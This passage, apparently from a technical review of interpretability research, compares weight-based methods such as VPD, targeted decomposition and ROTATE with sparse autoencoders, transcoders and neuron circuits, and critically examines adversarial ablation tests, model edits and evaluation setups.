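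Pruning without an adversary leaves only six subcomponents for the princess prompt, almost exactly the strongest ones in the two pathways. It also leaves six for the prince prompt. The gender pathway in the prince graph is less specific and is active in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something marks the subject as female.

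### Are six subcomponents enough?

The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun under different masks. The adversary takes four steps.

| Graph | Original model | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, 150 subcomponents | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Princess, 6 subcomponents | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Prince, 160 subcomponents | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

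The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" on their own. They even produce it in "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895. But they do not suppress other pathways that favour different words, so an adversary can ruin the prediction by choosing which of those pathways to keep. A graph pruned with random masks had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 against an adversary.

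Bushnaq and colleagues infer that subnetworks found by masking without an adversary are likely to have the same flaw. They think a large fraction of published work on subnetworks uses this method.

The princess example alone gives limited support for that. The larger graph had an advantage in the test because its pruning included a four-step adversary and the smaller graph's did not. The larger graph still lost about a quarter of the original probability. The full decomposition collapsed under 160 steps, and the researchers don't report a test that long for the graphs. The larger graph is clearly more robust, but they acknowledge that it isn't a complete account either.

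They also see a warning sign in the fact that small graphs often predict the correct token better than the original model does. The larger graph does this too, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 when the importances are used as masks. This may be because the pruning objective rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original model's probability of 0.586.

In a second case, which gives better evidence, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. The graph pruned against an adversary has 158 subcomponents, five of them in the output matrix of the second layer's attention. Removing these five from the original model cuts the probability to 0.015, so they clearly matter. Removing them from the graph cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1.000 in the simpler test, which uses the importances as masks, so only the adversarial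 test correctly shows that the original model depends on them.

The bracket graph also led to a correct prediction. None of the queries it uses seems to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might also predict a closing bracket right after "u". It does, with ">" as its top prediction at a probability of 0.119. Other ablations helped separate the steps. For example, when the third layer's attention outputs are left out of the graph, the probability of ">" falls to 0.02 and that of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but favors the wrong kind.

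Whether the inference extends to other methods depends on what a paper claims about its subnetwork. If it claims only that the subnetwork is sufficient for a task, the six subcomponents would meet that standard too. An adversary tests the stronger claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues did not attack subnetworks found by other methods, which often remove whole neurons or heads and may replace them with average activations. Their warning is plausible for those methods but still needs to be tested.

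### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Tracing a computation should make it possible to change it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after an opening such as ":" or "=". The edit had to distinguish emoticons from the many other uses of colons, so linking ":" to "o" would not work. At least six subcomponents of the down-projection in the third layer's MLP are active at the start of emoticons and hardly anywhere else.

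The researchers chose one of these and replaced its writing vector. If $u_o$ is the unembedding row for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V_c^\top.$$

This removes the old subcomponent and adds one that reads from the same direction but writes along $-u_o$. The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's reading is negative at the start of an emoticon. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and a reading of −2, the edit adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of "o".

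The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended, but it also changed other predictions. The researchers measured these side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on general text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a low-rank matrix to add to the existing weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but a worse one on general text. With 947, it had a better trade-off on both.

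So ordinary fine-tuning works better than the edit if there are enough examples. The researchers also used the decomposition to choose those examples, selecting tokens where the chosen subcomponent was important. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model had subcomponents dedicated to it. They also tried only one way of editing, and a better writing direction might disturb the last layer less.

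### Fine-tuning a single number

In a later exploratory experiment, one of the researchers combined the two approaches by training only the multipliers of existing subcomponents. Each multiplier starts at 1, and training can increase it, shrink it or make it negative. This strengthens, weakens or reverses what the subcomponent does, but can't add anything new.

The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while keeping its ability to predict English. The first version adjusted 16 subcomponents. According to their labels, most were about foreign languages in general and only one was specifically about German. Adjusting only that one, which is in the value matrix of the fourth layer, worked better.

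About four German tokens were enough to raise the loss on German to 10.83 nats, the level of random guessing, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. The best solution made the multiplier negative. LoRA needed 32 German tokens for the same effect on the loss when it trained adapters for all 24 matrices. When restricted to the same value matrix, LoRA needed fewer than 32 tokens but more than the single multiplier did.

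By mistake, the training penalised damage to English but not to other languages. LoRA often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too, even when it was restricted to the one matrix. The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost unchanged but damaged Italian, and a closer look at the texts that activate the subcomponent indicated that it isn't purely German.

The comparison of token counts understates the data behind the multiplier, because VPD had already processed German text to find the subcomponent and a language model had labelled it from examples. The researcher also chose the subcomponent only after an edit with 16 subcomponents had damaged the model's performance in other languages. Even so, the labels helped the researcher see why that edit was too broad and narrow it.

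### Decomposing only what some inputs need

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute if the goal is to study or edit one behaviour. Running the method only on relevant text, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* does with two sentences about sport, takes less compute but leaves most of the weights unconstrained. For a single input vector $x$, the rank-one matrix $Wx\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ gives the same output as $W$, whatever mechanisms $W$ contains. Ablating components found this way can have unpredictable effects on other text.

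*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) avoids this by training on two streams of data. On the target text, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output by themselves, because an adversary can remove any part of the leftover component. On general text, the leftover component stays in place and only the subcomponents vary. The importance penalty applies to both streams but excludes the leftover component. Mechanisms that the model never uses on the target text therefore end up in the leftover component, and training pushes the remaining subcomponents to interfere as little as possible on other text.

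In the toy network for compressed computation, targeting three of the 100 inputs recovered exactly the three matching subcomponents in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. But the result is not always a subset of the full decomposition. In the five-feature toy network with an identity matrix, targeting one feature recovered only the slice of the matrix that the feature uses, while targeting three features recovered the whole matrix.

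The same merging happens in language models. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", in the four-layer model that VPD had already decomposed. They found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Sixty-nine of the 77 closely matched subcomponents found by decomposing the two prompts separately. Two runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on what the subcomponents read. Full decompositions with different seeds agree less, with average best-match cosine similarities of about 0.5. Some disagreement is expected, because a mechanism of higher rank can be split in many ways.

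### A model that only knows CSS

The largest target was CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. The CSS decomposition found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and took about 7% of the computation. When the model ran with only these subcomponents, its divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS, which means that the tokens the original model predicts kept, on average, a bit more than half their probability. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, so those tokens kept less than a seventh of their probability on average. The reduced model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python.

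Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used on other kinds of text, so deleting them all would affect more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

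They then tested the same two import prompts on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about three times as many as in the four-layer model. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. By removing the ones specific to one prompt, they could erase that prompt's completion, "np" or "pd", while keeping the divergence on other text below 0.01. When they ran the decomposition on the prompts without the general text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects.

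A harder test was to swap the two completions. The researchers exchanged the writing vectors within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention value matrix and the other in an MLP down-projection. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many attempts. The result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because training never optimises subcomponents to work after such a swap. However, short memorised phrases are easier to edit than facts that a model can express in many ways.

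Redundancy is a particular danger when erasing knowledge, because if two mechanisms do the same job, the decomposition may keep one and put the other in the leftover. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a token in two attention layers, either of which could do it alone. They then looked for subcomponents whose removal hurts the reduced model but barely affects the full one. They found signs of missing mechanisms for CSS but not for the import prompts. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it can't rule out other hidden copies.

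### Grouping subcomponents across layers

VPD's grouping algorithm connected some subcomponents from different layers. In the bracket graph, it joined a value subcomponent from the second layer with two from the third. All three are important mainly on left angle brackets.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* measures how strongly the importances of each pair of subcomponents correlate across many inputs, links the correlated pairs in a graph, and divides the graph into clusters. This method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters that span several layers and seem to track features such as important entities and verb tense. These interpretations are based on the texts that activate each cluster most strongly, and the paper leaves causal tests to future work.

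Correlation is an imperfect guide to shared mechanisms. Two unrelated subcomponents can correlate because the model uses both on the same kind of text, and two that work together can correlate only weakly. For example, query 316 and key 329 jointly produce attention to the previous token, but they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. If we treat importance as yes or no at each token, their correlation can be at most 0.24, even if the key is important whenever the query is, so a method based on correlation could easily miss this mechanism, which is one of the clearest in the model.

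## Comparisons with methods based on activations

The main quantitative comparisons with activation-based methods cover two weight-based methods: ROTATE, which works on single neurons, and VPD, which works on whole networks. In both cases, the method's developers ran the tests and chose the baselines, so the test setup matters.

### ROTATE and sparse autoencoders

ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looks for directions near a neuron's weight vector that align strongly with a few vocabulary tokens. The researchers call these directions vocabulary channels. For example, the gate of one neuron in Gemma 2 2B has a channel for "until" and another for "negative". To divide the same weights using SAEs, the researchers took published SAEs for the residual stream and kept the 15 features that aligned best with each neuron's gate.

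A language model described each channel and each SAE feature in words, and the researchers tested the descriptions for faithfulness and for coverage, which the paper calls completeness. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a description and 40 unrelated ones. The description passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit. For coverage, the researchers took texts that strongly activate a neuron and found the channel that best matched each text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then had to pick that channel's description from a list that also included four descriptions from other neurons.

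The table shows success rates for 100 random neurons per layer and, in each case, includes only the better of two SAE baselines. Chance is 17–25% for faithfulness and 20% for coverage.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Coverage, ROTATE | Coverage, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
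| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE leads in every comparison, but it had 50 channels per neuron against 15 SAE features. This helps it on coverage, because the best of 50 candidates will usually fit a text better than the best of 15. Its lead on faithfulness is more convincing, because limiting the SAEs to their best-aligned features may even have helped them.

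ROTATE's coverage also depends on the choice of layers. The researchers picked these four because their weights should align well with the vocabulary. In five other layers, ROTATE's coverage was only 36–44%, about what the SAE features achieved in the chosen layers. There are no SAE scores for those five layers, so we don't know whether ROTATE is ahead there.

The comparison is also limited because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose individual neurons. The result shows that these SAE features are worse than ROTATE's channels for decomposing a neuron, but it doesn't show which method better explains the model as a whole.

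Another baseline, which is relevant to Davies's word lists, splits a neuron's own token list into groups of 50, starting from the top, and treats each group as a channel. On 20 neurons in Gemma, it scored 10% on faithfulness and 4% on coverage, both below chance. Reading further down the list evidently can't replace separating the concepts first.

### Descriptions of whole neurons

A language model described each whole neuron by merging the descriptions of 25 gate channels and 25 up-projection channels into a text of at most 50 words. The researchers compared these descriptions with two kinds of activation-based description on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote the first kind from the 20 texts that activate the neuron most and the top tokens of the neuron's weights. The second kind came from Transluce, a research organisation whose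 system writes several candidate descriptions and scores them by how well they predict the neuron's activations.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given an activating text and two descriptions, and chose the one that better explained the activation. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a description won only if it was chosen both times. ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as the competing descriptions. The advantage over Transluce was largest on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts from the Pile, ROTATE and the first baseline were nearly tied, as expected, because descriptions based on the strongest activations should do best on those activations.

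The judge's instructions favoured ROTATE, whose descriptions tend to be lists of themes. The judge was told that a description should win if any one of its themes fits the text, and that extra themes should not be penalised. One ROTATE description, for a neuron in layer 12, lists the word "the", workplace interactions, logins, compass directions and possibly female names. It beat Transluce's "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation" on a text about a cruise to the Panama Canal. In another comparison, both descriptions were mainly about sleep, but the text was C++ code. ROTATE's description also mentioned code, and it won.

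A long list of themes will also fit many texts on which the neuron is inactive. The comparison included no such texts, so it didn't penalize descriptions for being too broad. The researchers checked the judge against three graduate students on 50 comparisons, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the students followed the same instructions as the judge, so this check can't reveal a problem with the instructions.

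The first baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. In a preliminary test on 20 neurons, the researchers tried it with and without the top tokens of the weights. For negative activations, the version without the tokens won 62% of its comparisons and the version with them won 47%. The researchers used the version with the tokens anyway, reasoning that it had more information.

So ROTATE's descriptions cover more of what activates a neuron, especially at moderate activation strengths. Whether they are better overall depends on how much false alarms matter, and the comparison didn't measure how often those occur.

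### VPD and transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's sparse version and measured how much the model's loss rose. A good method keeps the rise small while using few active units.

It isn't obvious how to count the units, because a transcoder latent (one entry of its dictionary) handles both reading and writing for an MLP, while VPD has separate subcomponents for the MLP's two matrices. A cross-layer latent can also write to several layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three ways. To see how much the counting method matters, suppose that every transcoder layer has 20 active latents and every VPD matrix has 20 active subcomponents. With the dimensions of their model, the counts are roughly as follows.

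| Way of counting | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per layer or matrix | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active units per MLP output, on average | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Parameters in all active units | 123,000 | 215,000 | 614,000 |

The third count is the least favorable to VPD, because each of its MLP subcomponents has 3,840 numbers and a per-layer latent has 1,536. VPD still had a smaller rise in loss at the same sparsity under all three counts.

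However, the methods had different training objectives. VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measures. Transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output separately, and small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to transcoders. When they also trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared.

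VPD's one remaining advantage in the matched comparison was that it did not overfit to its training objective, while the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on. This is likely because a transcoder can output any vector that lowers its training loss, while VPD can only scale pieces of the original matrices up or down. The comparison is evidence that VPD is more robust, but not that it gives shorter explanations for the same accuracy.

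None of the three counts includes the parts of each method that determine which units are active. A transcoder determines this from the input to a single MLP, while VPD's importance network uses information from the whole model and from later tokens. The network's training does not reward it for favouring the correct next token, but it has far more information for selecting units, which could account for part of VPD's performance.

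### Finding the intruder

Sparsity doesn't measure whether a person can understand the units. To compare units on this, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, in which a language model sees four texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. If a unit responds only to emoticons, a passage of tax law is easy to spot among four texts with emoticons. If the four texts have nothing in common, the model has to guess and will be right 20% of the time.

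VPD's score depends heavily on how high a subcomponent's causal importance must be for it to count as active. With a threshold of zero, many of the texts had only tiny importance values. A threshold of 0.1 raised the score drastically. At that threshold, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The threshold is partly justified, since leaving out the subcomponents below it barely raises the model's loss. But the published scores cover several thresholds for VPD and none for the transcoders, whose weak activations may be noisy too. Causal importance also comes from the large importance network, so some of the coherence may come from that network rather than from the weights. A simpler measure, closer to a transcoder's activation, would be how strongly the subcomponent responds to its input.

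Intruder detection also tests only whether a unit's texts resemble each other, so a unit can pass even if the model never uses it. VPD scores about the same as ordinary transcoders on this test, and the case for preferring it has to rest on other evidence.

### Adding capacity

The methods differ more clearly when they are given more components. In theory, parameter decomposition should avoid the feature splitting seen in transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition (about 19,000 to 156,000). They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens.

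The number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 at every size, and VPD's sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. The researchers report the same pattern for VPD or SPD in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model. In transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents, by contrast, nearly all the latents were in use. A further check indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

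This is the best evidence so far that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting in practice. But the number of subcomponents also depends on how strongly the researchers choose to penalise important subcomponents during training, so it doesn't show that the model has about 7,000 mechanisms. The set of subcomponents is also less stable than their number, since decompositions with different random seeds match only loosely.

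The capacity test's count is also lower than that of the main decomposition, which has 9,972 subcomponents in use. In the main decomposition, a subcomponent counted as in use if its average importance was above one millionth. Since no importance exceeds 1, any such subcomponent must be active more than once per million tokens. The capacity test's criterion should therefore give a higher count, unless it ignored small importances or covered only some of the matrices.

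### Plain neurons as a baseline

SAEs, transcoders and VPD replace neurons with new units, on the assumption that neurons are a poor basis for explaining a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption by comparing neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison used a standard test of subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". For each of four sentence types, the comparison used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons or features that matter most, and another 40 to test them. The test kept only the selected units and replaced every other unit's activation with its average.

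If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. For example, if the difference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every unit replaced and 3.8 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is $3.3/3.5 \approx 0.94$. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the model's preference for the correct verb.

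Two changes from earlier work greatly improved the results for neurons. The first was to use the neurons' own activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to select neurons with a better method, RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of $m$. RelP calculates this gradient with the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of the SiLU held constant.

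RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers, as a gated MLP does. Suppose the two numbers are 2 and 3, with product 6. Each number's gradient is the other number, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for both. The total is 12, which counts the product twice. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each number and a total of 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while the earlier method, integrated gradients, used ten in these experiments.

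With both changes, about 200 neurons (about 0.04% of the model's neurons) were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma models. They also traced how Llama gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and could change the answer by steering small groups of neurons.

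This is encouraging for methods that start from single neurons, such as Davies's decoding, Gerstner and Schütze's classes, and ROTATE. If a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, a researcher can use data to find them and then study each one's weights, without having to train a new dictionary or account for its reconstruction error.

But a task can depend on only a few neurons even if some of them have more than one meaning. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in a passage of code, so its decoded words could still be a mixture. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task with short sentences. And the circuits weren't tested against an adversary. For VPD, such a test exposed failures that simpler ablations had missed.

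The result also makes neurons a stronger baseline for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders but not with neurons, so it remains unclear how much sparsity VPD gains over neurons.

### Data, cost and scope

The next table compares the main methods, with SAEs and transcoders in the last row.

| Method | What it treats as a feature | Data | Cost | Architecture | Largest model | How researchers checked it |
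|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies's decoding | Token that a neuron's up-projection points towards | None | Under 15 minutes for all neurons | Transformer MLPs | Llama 3.1 8B | Clamping neurons |
| Gerstner and Schütze's classes | Direction that a neuron reads or writes | None for the classes, 20 million tokens for examples | A few cosines per neuron | Gated MLPs | At least 8 billion parameters | Top texts for selected neurons |
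| Gibson's context neurons | Kind of text that activates a neuron | One calibration text | One run of the model, then matrix products | First layer, with added position vectors | GPT-2 Small | Estimated against actual inputs on 1,000 texts |
| ROTATE | Vocabulary channel | None to find channels, the Pile to describe them | 6.7 GPU-hours per Llama layer | Gated or plain MLPs | Llama 3.1 8B | Activations on generated sentences, language-model judges |
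| Bilinear eigenvectors | Eigenvector of an interaction matrix | None with the unembedding, SAE training data in deeper models | One eigendecomposition per output | Bilinear MLPs | 335 million parameters | Attacks on the model, a known rule |
| χ-nets | Direction shared by all outputs | None | Grows with the fourth power of width | Stacks of bilinear layers | Small image classifiers | Accuracy after removing directions |
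| APD | Input property that activates a component | Inputs to the network | Memory for one copy of the network per component | Any, in principle | Toy networks | Known mechanisms |
| SPD | Input property that makes a subcomponent important | Inputs to the network | One small MLP per subcomponent | Any, in principle | Layers of GPT-2 Small, on two sentences | Known mechanisms, ablations |
| VPD | As for SPD | 13 billion tokens | More than twice the computation used to train the model | Any, in principle | 67 million parameters | Random and adversarial masks, edits |
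| Targeted decomposition | As for SPD, on chosen text | Chosen text and general text | 7% of a full decomposition for CSS | Any, in principle | 85 million parameters outside the embeddings | Removing and swapping subcomponents |
| Neuron circuits with RelP | Single neuron | 300 sentence pairs per task | One backward pass per input | Transformer MLPs | Gemma 2 9B | Ablating the circuit or everything else |
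| SAEs and transcoders | Dictionary entry | Activations on a large body of text | Training a dictionary, usually one per layer | Most layers, though attention is harder | One layer of GPT-4 | Reconstruction, top texts, interventions |

The amount of compute ROTATE needs is uncertain. The paper also reports that extracting one channel from each of 5,000 neurons takes 11 minutes. At that rate, extracting 50 channels from each neuron in a Llama layer would take about 26 GPU-hours instead of 6.7. Both figures are small compared with the compute needed to decompose a whole network.

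As the table shows, some weight-based methods still depend on a dataset. Others find features without running the model, but nearly all of these rely on outputs that already have labels, such as tokens or image classes. The middle layers of bilinear language models have no such labels, so researchers needed an SAE, and therefore the data used to train it.

Methods that find features in the weights often still use data to describe or check those features. ROTATE extracts its channels from the weights alone, but the model that described them was also given up to five activating texts from the Pile for each channel. The descriptions that beat the activation-based baselines therefore relied partly on activations too. Testing descriptions written only from the tokens would show how much the weights contribute.

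Parameter decomposition depends on data from the start, because the text it uses determines which subcomponents are worth separating. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, but this limits the dependence only if the text is varied.

To measure how much the choice of text matters in practice, one could decompose the same model on two different bodies of text and see whether the subcomponents match less well than those from two decompositions on the same text with different random seeds.
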